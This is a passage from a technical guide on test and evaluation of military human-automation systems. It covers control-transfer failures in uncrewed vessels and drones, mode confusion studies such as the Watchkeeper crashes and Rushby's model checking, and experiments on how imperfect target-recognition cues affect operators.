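Much less is known about two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of a harbour when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed the accident on an "inadvertent command". The Navy did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it.

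In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the second boat then appears to continue on its course.

A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. No official investigation of either accident appears to be public.

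Calling these failures of control transfer is therefore only an inference. In June, the engine apparently responded normally to a command to start, and the towboat's captain can hardly have known that anyone or anything could still start it. Public accounts of the July incident do not show who could have stopped the second boat or whether they knew that the first had stalled.

Testers can still base trials on both accidents. Before a tow, they could have every operator and program that might command the boat try to start its engine, and check that all the attempts fail. In a simulator, they could stall one boat in a group and measure how long it takes someone to stop or divert the others. Kopeikin and colleagues distinguish between controllers that engineers designed together and those that first work together in the field. Some of the Navy's boats used control software from another company,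 so these trials should include the same mix of boats and software that the fleet will use.

### Building the authority matrix

Testers first list every function that can be transferred and every person, station or program that can hold it. On the McCain, steering, the left throttle and the right throttle would each need an entry because the crew could transfer them separately. A single entry for "control of the ship" would have missed the McCain's problem. The list of holders should include emergency stations, onboard software and any outside program that can send commands.

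For each function, testers then compare who has control with who believes they have it. Software's "belief" is its stored record of who is in charge. The table shows this comparison for the steering of Kite 2, which is one of the invented uncrewed aircraft from the hazard analysis and can be commanded by both a fighter crew and a ground crew.

| Who can steer Kite 2 | Only the fighter crew thinks it can | Only the ground crew thinks it can | Both think they can | Neither thinks it can |
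|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fighter crew only** | Correct | Ground crew's commands have no effect, and the fighter crew does not steer | Ground crew's commands have no effect | Fighter crew has control but does not use it |
| **Ground crew only** | Fighter crew's commands have no effect, and the ground crew does not steer | Correct | Fighter crew's commands have no effect | Ground crew has control but does not use it |
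| **Both** | Ground crew may change the route by accident | Fighter crew may change the route by accident | Crews may send conflicting routes | Either crew may change the route by accident |
| **Neither** | Fighter crew's commands have no effect | Ground crew's commands have no effect | Neither crew's commands have any effect | Each crew may assume the other is steering |

Only two of the 16 cells are safe. After the helmsman's report, the McCain's situation resembled the top right cell. One station had control of the steering, but everyone thought the steering had failed.

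Each of *n* possible holders may or may not have control and may or may not think so, which gives 4^*n* combinations. The McCain's five steering stations would give 1,024. If the software allows exactly one station to steer at a time, there are 5 × 2^5 = 160, and in five of these every station is right about whether it has control. Engineers can check automatically whether the software ever allows no station or more than one to steer, so crews need to test only the combinations that can occur. The methods that Johnson and Kopeikin developed for finding unsafe handoffs on paper can help testers choose among those.

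Testing with the matrix would not have caught the start of the Nogales accident. The pilot had control and knew it when the fuel shut off, so his situation belonged in a correct cell. Testers therefore also need to check whether the new controller in each correct cell knows the settings and faults that come with control.

### Testing detection and recovery

To test a cell, testers let the crew settle into normal work and then create the mismatch. For example, they could use the simulator to transfer steering to the ground crew without telling either crew, as if someone had pressed the wrong button. A minute later, they could add a storm ahead of Kite 2 so that somebody has to turn it. The testers record who notices the problem, what alerts them and how the crews fix it. They should also count any extra transfers, since the attempts to recover on the McCain made the confusion worse.

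Staged mismatches show how well crews recover but not how often they get into trouble. For that, testers need routine transfers that they do not tamper with. The two results combine as

P(failed transfer) = P(mismatch) × P(no recovery in time, given a mismatch).

If crews produce a mismatch in 2 percent of routine transfers and fail to recover in time from 30 percent of mismatches, 0.6 percent of transfers fail. A force that makes 1,000 transfers a year should expect about six failures. This estimate assumes that crews recover from their own slips as reliably as from staged ones. The estimate may be too low, because someone who has just pressed the wrong button often has a reason to think it was the right one.

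Testers then repeat the transfers under harder conditions:

- **Lost link.** The connection drops halfway through. If Kite 2 receives the fighter crew's acceptance but its confirmation never arrives, the fighter crew has control without knowing. A further message to confirm the confirmation would not solve this, because that message could get lost too.
- **Delay.** The ground crew sends a turn just before it gives up control, and the order arrives after the fighter crew has taken over. Kite 2 should reject it.
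- **Refusal.** The ground crew offers control, but the fighter crew is busy and declines. The ground crew has to notice that it is still in charge.
- **Simultaneous requests.** Both crews ask for control within the same second. One should get it, and both displays should show which.
- **Busy task.** The transfer comes during an attack, a radio call or heavy traffic. The McCain's captain split the duties because the helmsman was overloaded, so a trial that includes only quiet transfers would leave out the conditions that often prompt them.

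Most of these tests belong in a simulator. In a live test, a safety operator needs an independent way to stop the vehicle. Testers must check this stop mechanism separately so that it does not become another untested source of commands.

### Measuring gaps, overlaps and wrong beliefs

The Department of Defense acknowledges in its 2025 guidebook that its measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. For transfers, three times cover most of what testers need:

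- **Time with no controller:** how long the vehicle would accept steering commands from nobody.
- **Time with two controllers:** how long it would accept them from more than one party.
- **Time until a wrong belief is corrected:** how long passes between the moment someone becomes wrong about who has control and the moment they show that they know the truth.

Computer logs can supply the first two. The third also needs voice recordings and questions after the event, because testers can only infer what people believe from what they say and do.

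Suppose the ground crew returns control of Kite 2 to the fighter crew while the aircraft is flying at 250 metres a second. From when the ground crew releases control until the fighter crew accepts it, the aircraft holds its last heading and neither crew can steer it.

| Time | Event | Distance flown since release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The ground crew releases control | 0 |
| 1 second | The offer appears on the fighter crew's screen | 0.25 km |
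| 5 seconds | The fighter crew finishes a radio call and accepts | 1.25 km |
| 6 seconds | Kite 2 begins to accept the fighter crew's commands | 1.5 km |
| 14 seconds | The fighter crew has checked the map and orders a turn | 3.5 km |

Kite 2 has no controller for six seconds, during which it flies 1.5 kilometres, but it flies 3.5 kilometres before anyone steers it. If a friendly helicopter's operating area began 4 kilometres ahead, Kite 2 would be two seconds away from it when the order to turn arrived.

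Testers can set the pass mark by working backwards from the nearest danger. If *d* is the distance available, *v* the speed and *r* the time the new controller needs to give a useful command, then

longest acceptable gap = *d*/*v* − *r*.

At 250 metres per second, it takes 12 seconds to cover the 3 kilometres available. Giving a command takes eight seconds, so the longest acceptable gap is four seconds, and this transfer would fail because its gap is six. The same gap might be harmless for a ship in open water, which covers only about 60 metres in six seconds at 20 knots.

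A team can score perfectly on the first two measures and still have an accident. As far as the official reports show, one station always had control of the McCain's steering, so the time with no controller was probably close to zero. Only the third measure would have revealed the problem, which lasted for minutes. Testers should also report the longest times, not just the averages. If 19 transfers have no gap and one has a gap of 40 seconds, the average gap is only two seconds.

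### Comparing the remedies

One remedy is *positive acknowledgement*, in which the giver keeps control until the receiver accepts it. This prevents gaps in control and makes it harder for one station to take control by accident. The McCain's computer-assisted modes had a similar safeguard that required action at both stations, but Soule notes that the crew typically used backup manual mode, which lacked it. A trial should therefore use the modes that crews choose in service. Acknowledgement also takes time, and a frozen or destroyed console cannot take part in it. Designers usually need to add an override for such cases, and testers have to check that crews don't start using it for routine transfers.

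Designers can also make sure that the controls match. After the Nogales crash, they proposed blocking any transfer between consoles whose levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not judge the change because it had not received the design details it had requested. A block would have kept the fuel on, but it could also leave nobody able to steer the aircraft while the pilot looked for the mismatched lever. Another option is for the new console to keep the current settings whatever the position of its levers. The levers would then show the wrong settings until someone moved them. Motors could move them instead, but would add cost and parts that could fail. To compare these options, testers could freeze one console while the other's lever is in its usual camera position, then record engine shutdowns and the time until the pilot can steer again.

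A *safe default state* is what the vehicle does when nobody controls it. The Predator's lost-link route was meant to serve this purpose, but it included no way to restart a stopped engine. If contact never returned, even a healthy aircraft would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The NTSB also found that pilots did not know the path the aircraft would take first. One pilot had not raised the lost-link altitude after flying to a new area, so the aircraft could have descended below its approved airspace.

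The safe response to a lost link therefore depends on the vehicle's situation. A boat under tow should keep its engine off, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane may cause a collision. A default response can also interrupt the mission, and an enemy able to jam the link could trigger it at will. Testers can cut the link at several points in a mission and ask the crew to predict the vehicle's response before they see it.

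Simpler controls might prevent some mistakes. In a passage quoted by Task & Purpose, the NTSB called the separate transfer of each shaft's throttle on the McCain "unnecessarily complex". It added that the touch screen gave the lee helmsman no physical sign that the throttles had separated. Physical throttles would provide one, but installing them would require refitting each ship.

Training avoids the refit but has to continue as long as the ships are in service. The NTSB recommended that helmsmen and lee helmsmen demonstrate that they can transfer steering and thrust between all the bridge stations, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*. Naval Safety Command warns that a sailor qualified on one version of a system may not be able to operate another version safely. A trial of the training should therefore include sailors who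 recently arrived from ships with different consoles.

The remedies also affect one another. Suppose crews test two designs, one with acknowledgement and one without, making 20 routine transfers and 20 transfers from a frozen console with each. With acknowledgement, they make no accidental transfers but take 25 seconds to get control from a frozen console. Without it, they make two accidental transfers but take only five seconds. Kite 2 would fly another 5 kilometres in the extra 20 seconds. If it circles in a safe place whenever a console freezes, the delay may not matter and acknowledgement is probably the better choice. If it flies straight on, the delay could be more dangerous than the accidental transfers. Testers should therefore try the remedies together, in the combination the programme intends to field.

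## Testing whether operators know what the automation is doing

An operator can have undisputed control of an aircraft and still not know what its automation is doing or will do next, so testers have to find out during the trial what she believes about the automation.

### How operators lose track of the mode

Mode confusion often begins when automation changes modes without a command. Airline pilots told Sarter and Woods that they were surprised when the automation did this because the aircraft had reached a target, such as an altitude, or to protect the aircraft.

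Suppose Kite 2 runs low on fuel, stops searching and heads home. A tap on the map now moves its landing site instead of its search area. A crew that missed the change could try to search enemy territory and instead send the aircraft to land there. The only sign of the change may have been one word changing in the corner of a busy screen.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did. The researchers built the flight around problems they had already seen in surveys and training sessions. They asked the pilots most of their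 questions at quiet moments, without stopping the simulation.

Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when they had to predict what the automation would do or deal with something unusual.

| Task | Results for the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle |
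| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 knew the correct altitude |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways and 7 knew none |
| Start a descent with the approach mode | 8 forgot to lower the altitude setting first, and the aircraft's failure to descend surprised them |

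Failing to disconnect the automatic throttle could have been serious. Below 64 knots, it keeps pushing the levers towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls them back may find them moving forward again. Of the four pilots who remembered to disconnect it, one did not know why this was necessary.

The researchers also cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. At the height the pilots were flying, this makes some markings disappear from the main display, and a warning flag appears only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the main display.

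Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on the mode that would use a new target they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups differed substantially on only three of the scenario's tasks. Pilots seemed to overestimate their knowledge, since they had more trouble in the simulator than earlier surveys had suggested. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. A programme that relies on questionnaires to find mode confusion will probably miss much of it.

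Every pilot used the same display, so the experiment can't show how much a better one would have helped. Many of the questions also tested what pilots knew about the system rather than what they noticed in flight. But this cockpit would have done well in a trial limited to routine tasks, even though most of the pilots could not have explained how to abort a take-off safely.

### The Watchkeeper crashes

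The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) describes a command that did not do what the crew expected. On 2 November 2015, a Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone, was returning to Boscombe Down airfield in thick fog. Watchkeeper lands itself, and the crew can command it to land or abort the landing but cannot move its control surfaces directly.

On the first approach, the drone's laser altimeters picked up reflections from cloud and measured a height of less than a metre when the drone was more than 300 feet up. The computer began checking for signs of a touchdown. The drone was not rolling along the runway 2.8 seconds later, so the computer aborted the landing and displayed the caution LAND STATUS TIMEOUT.

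About 20 seconds later, the crew sent the LAND command again, expecting the drone to resume its approach. But the drone had already left its landing mode and turned towards the first waypoint of the landing route. The crew aborted manually six seconds later.

The second approach also ended in an automatic abort. The crew talked it over with the officer who had authorised the flight, then selected "master override", which prevents all automatic aborts. On the third approach, the cloud again caused false altimeter readings, and at 325 feet the computer registered the drone as on the ground.

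The drone kept descending normally until it was 23 feet above the runway. The computer then began its post-landing routine, which includes lowering the nose to press the front wheel onto the runway. The drone pitched 35 degrees nose-down and hit the ground just over 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point. Nobody was hurt, but the drone was not worth the cost of repair.

Part of this was a design fault that engineers could have found without a crew, by feeding false heights to the landing software. But the automatic aborts had protected the drone from that fault twice before the crew switched them off. The caution did not mention the altimeters or the ground. Two settings in the override menu were also swapped, a known problem, so a crew that wanted to suppress the ground-proximity abort had to select "altitude deviation". According to FlightGlobal, the crew of another Watchkeeper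 had also selected master override before a crash in October 2014.

In June 2018, a third Watchkeeper touched down too far along a runway in Wales, and its computer did not register the landing. The drone automatically aborted near the end of the runway and climbed away, according to Forces News's *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019). The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres up, and it glided across a road into a tree. The drone could have completed the go-around and tried to land again. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018) attributes the crash to a manual override during an automated go-around. Neither account explains why the pilot cut the engine, so this may or may not have been mode confusion.

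Better training would have been hard to write, because the people responsible for the drone did not fully understand it either. Janes reports that after two more crashes in 2017, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority criticised the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence for this lack of understanding and for imposing "a disproportionate level of complexity" on the crews.

### When the operator has only been watching

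Operators can also lose track of the situation because the automation has left them little to do. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this problem, called out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, in a 1995 experiment. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying stored rules, until it failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

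The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the change from working through the problem to watching a machine do it. If so, keeping operators alert would be only a partial fix, because even an attentive observer may not gain the understanding that comes from making the decisions.

A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between a person and a computer. While the computer worked normally, operators benefited most from having it carry out the actions. When it failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

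More automation can therefore improve routine performance and still make failures worse. Suppose it reduces the share of wrong decisions from 4 to 2 percent when the software works, but raises it from 20 to 60 percent when the software fails. If the software fails in a fraction *f* of cases, the extra automation reduces errors overall only when

0.02 × (1 − *f*) > 0.40 × *f*,

which means that *f* must be below about 4.8 percent. A trial without any failures would always favour the extra automation, whatever the true value of *f*.

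Whether operators know what the automation is doing can matter in combat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three crew members. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which people might react too slowly, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued that crews had practised routine drills but lacked the expertise to supervise the system's decisions. The task force also found that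 the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, so the operators' role is only part of the explanation.

### Searching for mode confusion by computer

Engineers can look for some kinds of mode confusion before a crew is available. In *model checking*, a computer searches every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) also described what the operator believes and had the computer look for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions disagreed.

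His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. He set that altitude on the autopilot, which armed a function called altitude capture to stop the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level it off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain changed the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off, and because the capture function was no longer armed, nothing would stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed that altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

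| Event | Autopilot's mode | Will it stop the climb at 5,000 feet? | Does the pilot think it will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms altitude capture | Climbing at a set rate | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot changes the climb rate | Climbing at a set rate | No | Yes |

Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its mode (one of four) and whether capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed the autopilot would stop the climb. That gives at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. He then told the program that the following must always hold:

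pilot expects the climb to stop = (capture is armed) or (autopilot is levelling off).

The program found the captain's sequence in 0.24 seconds on a computer of the time. A simulator trial would reveal it only if a crew happened to change the climb rate while the aircraft was levelling off.

The method is also useful for checking repairs. Leveson and Palmer had studied the same autopilot by hand and proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new problem. A pilot who temporarily held a lower altitude would disarm the capture function without realising it.

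He corrected that, and the program found another disagreement. If a pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel the capture while the aircraft was levelling off, it would level off anyway. After he made the autopilot ignore the button at that point, the program found no more disagreements.

Rushby then added a forgetful pilot, whose belief could become wrong at any time, and many errors appeared. He next added a light that showed whether capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot checked it before every action. None of the pilot's actions then led to a surprise. The light therefore gives the pilot enough information, but only a trial with real pilots can show whether they look at it.

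Engineers could have applied the method to Watchkeeper by describing an operator who believes that LAND always resumes the approach. The search should then return a short sequence: approach, automatic abort, LAND. But someone must first think of that belief or find it in the training manual, and real operators may hold other beliefs that nobody has thought of.

Larger systems can also be checked. Rushby notes that engineers in other fields routinely search tens of millions of states. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) report 52 mode changes in a vehicle system that each broke at least one of their rules for a clear interface. Such results show where drivers could become confused, but not how often they would.

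Rushby's simplified model contains no exact altitudes or speeds, and it permits some sequences that could never happen in flight, so engineers may have to discard false alarms. It also leaves out workload, attention and whether an operator will remember the right rule under pressure. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft to find problems early in design. But the simulated pilots do only what the simulation's designers have programmed them to do.

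### Testing crews' awareness

Testers can pause a simulator session without warning, blank the screens and ask each operator which mode the automation is in, what it will do next and how sure she is. If the pauses are random and Kite 2 spends 80 percent of a sortie searching, an operator who always answers "searching" will be right about 80 percent of the time. Testers should therefore place many of the pauses soon after a mode change. They should also count confident wrong answers separately, because an unsure operator is more likely to check before acting.

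Pauses interrupt the work, and the questions can remind operators of things they would otherwise miss. In Sarter and Woods's study, three of the pilots who had forgotten the automatic throttle realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it. Testers can reduce this problem by asking open questions, scoring only the first answer and having some crews fly the same scenario without any questions.

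Testers can also trigger a mode change that the crew didn't command and time how long the crew takes to notice. For example, they could lower Kite 2's simulated fuel level until it turns for home. The results have to include the crews that never notice. If seven out of ten crews notice within five seconds and the other three still haven't after a minute, an average of the recorded times would cover only the seven and make the display look effective. It would be more accurate to report that three out of ten crews hadn't noticed after a minute.

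Testers also need to know why a crew missed the change. An operator may not have looked at the display, or may have looked and not understood it. A brighter signal might help in the first case but probably not in the second. Slides by Mumaw (2000) describe a study designed to separate these explanations. Researchers tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight containing planned events, then tested the pilots' understanding of how the automation worked. A military trial could use both measures.

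To test for out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, testers can have the automation hand over the same problem to some crews after five quiet minutes and to others after two quiet hours. They should use different crews for each wait because a crew that has already seen the problem will expect it the second time. If crews divert Kite 2 in eight seconds after the short wait and 20 seconds after the long one, the longer wait has added 12 seconds, in which Kite 2 flies 3 kilometres at 250 metres a second.

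Speed alone is a poor measure, however. The Watchkeeper pilot who cut the engine at 12 metres presumably acted quickly, but the action was harmful. Testers should time the first correct action and record any harmful ones before it. They can also ask operators what they were thinking about during the quiet period. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied what 18 experienced pilots thought about while using the automation in a 747-400 simulator.

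The most direct test of an operator's understanding is a *prediction probe*. The operator predicts what the automation will do next, or what a command will do, and the testers then run the system to check. For example, testers could ask a Watchkeeper crew where the drone will go if the crew presses LAND after an automatic abort. A crew that expects it to continue towards the runway misunderstands the automation, and the testers can find this out without waiting for an accident.

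In a subtler version, Sarter and Woods had the instructor pull on the control yoke during a climb, which changed the autopilot's mode. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still stop at the altitude he had set. On a military system with two operators, testers could similarly have one operator change a mode and ask the other what will happen.

Programmes should score predictions separately for each mode. If a crew correctly predicts 38 of 40 commands while Kite 2 is searching but only 4 of 10 while it is returning home, the overall score is a respectable 84 percent, even though the crew got most of the return commands wrong.

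Official guidance does not cover every system that needs such tests. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems excludes automated tasks in human-operated systems, as well as decision aids that do not act physically. It probably does not cover cockpit automation like the 737's or software that only recommends targets.

Systems that use machine learning are harder to test because they may behave differently without any change of mode. A target-recognition program's display can look the same when the program moves from terrain it was trained on to terrain where it makes many mistakes. In 2022, the National Academies found little research or guidance on evaluating human-AI teams in conditions at the limits of the AI's abilities.

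Prediction probes can still help. Before the program labels an image, testers can ask the operator whether the label will be correct. For an AI agent that plans its own steps, they can ask the operator which steps to expect and compare the reply with the agent's log. An operator who expects the program to be right in unfamiliar terrain, where it is usually wrong, has little reason to check its labels.

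## Testing target recognition aids that give imperfect cues

Aided target recognition software marks possible targets on an operator's display and leaves the decision to her. The marks change where she looks and how she judges what she finds, even if she knows how often they are wrong.

Armed forces want these aids because people searching alone are slow and often miss targets, as Warden, Wickens and Rehberg (2023) note. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) had 29 soldiers search simulated infrared scenes for one person carrying a rifle among unarmed people. Within the 60 seconds allowed, the soldiers found the armed person in 89 percent of scenes without a cue and in almost all scenes with an accurate one. When the researchers moved the cue 5 degrees to one side, which often put it closer to someone unarmed, the soldiers still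 found the armed person in 98 percent of scenes.

But every scene contained an armed person, and every cue marked that person. The experiment therefore could not measure what soldiers do when a cue marks a harmless person or when the aid misses a dangerous one.

### Targets that the aid leaves unmarked

A cue seems to help mainly by showing people where to look. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025), in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, reached that conclusion after tracking the eyes of 20 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. An operator who spends more time on the marked spots has less time for the rest of the scene, where the aid may have missed a target.

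Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Display signaling in augmented reality*, had 16 military personnel fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft and search for camouflaged targets. An aid cued some of the targets, and its cues were either always right or right 75 percent of the time. The cues drew participants' attention away from unexpected targets. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that when the cues were only partly reliable, people more often noticed an unexpected target that appeared with a cued object. People may therefore have the most trouble catching an aid's omissions when the aid is nearly perfect.

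US Army researchers found a similar drawback among people doing a tank gunner's job. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) summarises their experiment from the previous year, in which reliable cues helped participants find hostile targets while they also operated a ground robot. With the cues, the same participants noticed significantly fewer civilians, whom the aid did not mark, so a test that counted only hostile targets would have shown the benefit and missed the drawback.

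A later Army experiment found almost no such drawback. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, Gardony and colleagues (2022) had 40 soldiers guard an entry point in virtual reality. On each trial, a figure in friendly or enemy camouflage walked towards them among civilians, and they decided whether to shoot him or let him pass. They also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. The aid surrounded the approaching figure with a yellow box or a soft glow, or showed nothing. It also wrongly marked three or four civilians at any time.

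Neither mark clearly changed how often the soldiers confused friend and enemy or how often they reported the civilian in the window. Overall, they reported the civilian 87.5 percent of the time. The soft glow frustrated soldiers more than having no aid did, and several complained of eye discomfort. Earlier work had suggested that a soft glow would distract people less than a box.

Gardony and colleagues suggest that their test was too easy. The civilian kept moving, could appear in only four windows and turned up in about 80 percent of trials, so the soldiers knew what to look for and roughly where. With the glow, the soldiers reported 90 percent of the civilians who appeared on a timer but only 81 percent of those who appeared while the soldiers were looking at the approaching figure. This difference is weak evidence of the same effect. The two results may not conflict, because Yeh and Wickens's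 participants overlooked targets they did not expect. Testers who want to measure this effect have to keep crews from working out what the aid will miss.

### How cues shift the threshold for calling something hostile

A cue can also change how much evidence an operator wants before she calls something hostile. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made under uncertainty, separates this from her ability to tell targets apart. Her *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is how well she distinguishes hostile vehicles from friendly ones. Her *decision criterion*, written *c*, is how much evidence she requires. If she calls a share *H* of hostile vehicles hostile and a share *F* of friendly vehicles hostile, then

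*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A positive *c* means that she is reluctant to say "hostile", and a negative *c* means that she says it readily.

Suppose an analyst without an aid correctly calls 80 percent of hostile vehicles hostile and wrongly calls 20 percent of friendly ones hostile. Her *d′* is about 1.7 and her *c* is 0. With cues, the percentages rise to 90 and 34. Her *d′* is still about 1.7, but her *c* falls to about −0.4, so she is no better at telling the vehicles apart and only says "hostile" more often. A tester who reported only the rise from 80 to 90 percent would make the aid look helpful, even though it put many more friendly vehicles at risk.

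A mark can shift the operator's criterion even if it carries no label. Suppose an aid marks 90 of 100 hostile soldiers and 50 of 100 friendly soldiers. About 64 percent of the marked soldiers are then hostile, compared with 17 percent of the unmarked, so the operator has good reason to be more suspicious of marked soldiers.

*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports a test of such an aid with 28 soldiers in a virtual environment. Depending on the condition, the aid was more likely to detect hostile figures, more likely to detect friendly ones, or equally likely to detect both. It helped the soldiers find figures, especially at night, and they distinguished friend from enemy better among marked figures than unmarked ones. They also adjusted their criterion for judging marked figures in the right direction for the aid's bias, but not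 far enough, which is a common pattern. The study suggests telling operators about any known bias. Testers could check whether this works by telling only half the crews.

An explicit estimate of threat can have a more worrying effect. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) added such an estimate to a modified version of the entry-point task and analysed results from 29 soldiers. In one condition, the aid showed only a box. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed how likely the approaching figure was to be an enemy.

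The estimates did not clearly reduce errors overall. The soldiers were cautious about calling a figure an enemy when the camouflage was unmixed and they had only the box. The researchers attribute this caution to training to avoid friendly fire. With either estimate, it disappeared for figures that started far away. For those figures, the researchers estimate that about 18 percent of "enemy" decisions were wrong with the box alone and about 33 percent with the dots, although the margins of error overlap.

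The simulated estimate was least accurate when the figure was farthest away, which seems to be when the soldiers relied on it most. A programming error delayed responses to the distant figures by about a second, so another team should repeat the test before designers draw firm conclusions.

### False cues compared with missing cues

An aid can mark something that isn't a target or fail to mark something that is. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment on both mistakes, using real radar images from flight tests in Florida. Twelve observers looked for a Scud missile launcher parked near a truck and a communications van. They saw 180 images with four cue boxes each, and the same images without boxes. The cues made the observers more confident, but overall they found the launcher 79 percent of the time with or without the boxes.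 The results differed greatly between images.

| What the four boxes marked | Launcher found | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 79% | 5.5 seconds |
| Background only | 71% | 8.3 seconds |
| Launcher, truck and background | 80% | 5.0 seconds |
| Launcher, truck, van and background | 88% | 4.2 seconds |

When every cue was false, the observers did worse than with no aid, but only in the harder scenes. Beside a line of trees, they found the launcher 61 percent of the time, against 80 percent with no aid. On open ground, they found it every time despite the false cues.

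False cues may not explain the whole difference. The 79 percent covers all 180 images, while the 71 percent covers only those in which the software had missed all three vehicles, and people may have found these images harder too. See and colleagues had the observers' answers to the same images without boxes, which would have allowed a fairer comparison, but they did not report one. The observers' *d′* was also not significantly lower with false cues than with no cues.

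Chen and Terrence compared two faulty aids. They had 24 students find targets from a simulated tank while operating a robot and answering questions. Each run had ten hostile targets and ten civilians. One aid marked all ten hostile targets but also gave eight false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but marked only two of the ten hostile targets. The researchers rated both as 60 percent reliable because each was right in 12 of 20 cases.

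On average, students found 66 percent of the hostile targets with the aid prone to false alarms and 55 percent with the aid prone to misses. But students who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better with the aid prone to misses, because they kept searching for themselves and apparently ignored many of the other aid's correct cues. The other students followed the cues closely, which helped them with the aid prone to false alarms and hurt them with the one prone to misses. The experiment had only 24 students and no unaided runs, so it can't show whether either aid was better than none.

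Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, found a clearer difference. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in a series of simulated landscapes. One group's aid sometimes put a tank symbol over a house, while the other group's aid left some tanks unmarked. Even a fairly small number of false symbols made people miss more tanks than with no aid, whereas unmarked tanks never made them do worse. People shown many false symbols searched for less time and clicked on more houses. Both groups trusted their aids about equally, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the difference.

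This result partly contradicts the "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop responding to an aid that gives many false alarms. Some of Chen and Terrence's students seem to have stopped responding, but Monfort and colleagues' participants became more willing to accept false cues. In the group with false symbols, the experiment also changed the number of real tanks along with the aid's reliability. The least reliable aid came with only nine real tanks, while the other group always had 36. People may search less thoroughly when targets are rare, which could account for some of the missed tanks.

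A single reliability figure is therefore a poor requirement for an aid. Chen and Terrence cite a review which found that aids less than about 70 percent reliable are worse than no aid. In Monfort and colleagues' experiment, how reliable an aid had to be to help people varied with the kind of mistake it made and the distance to the target. A requirement should at least set separate limits for false cues and missed targets.

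### Why a trial full of targets is misleading

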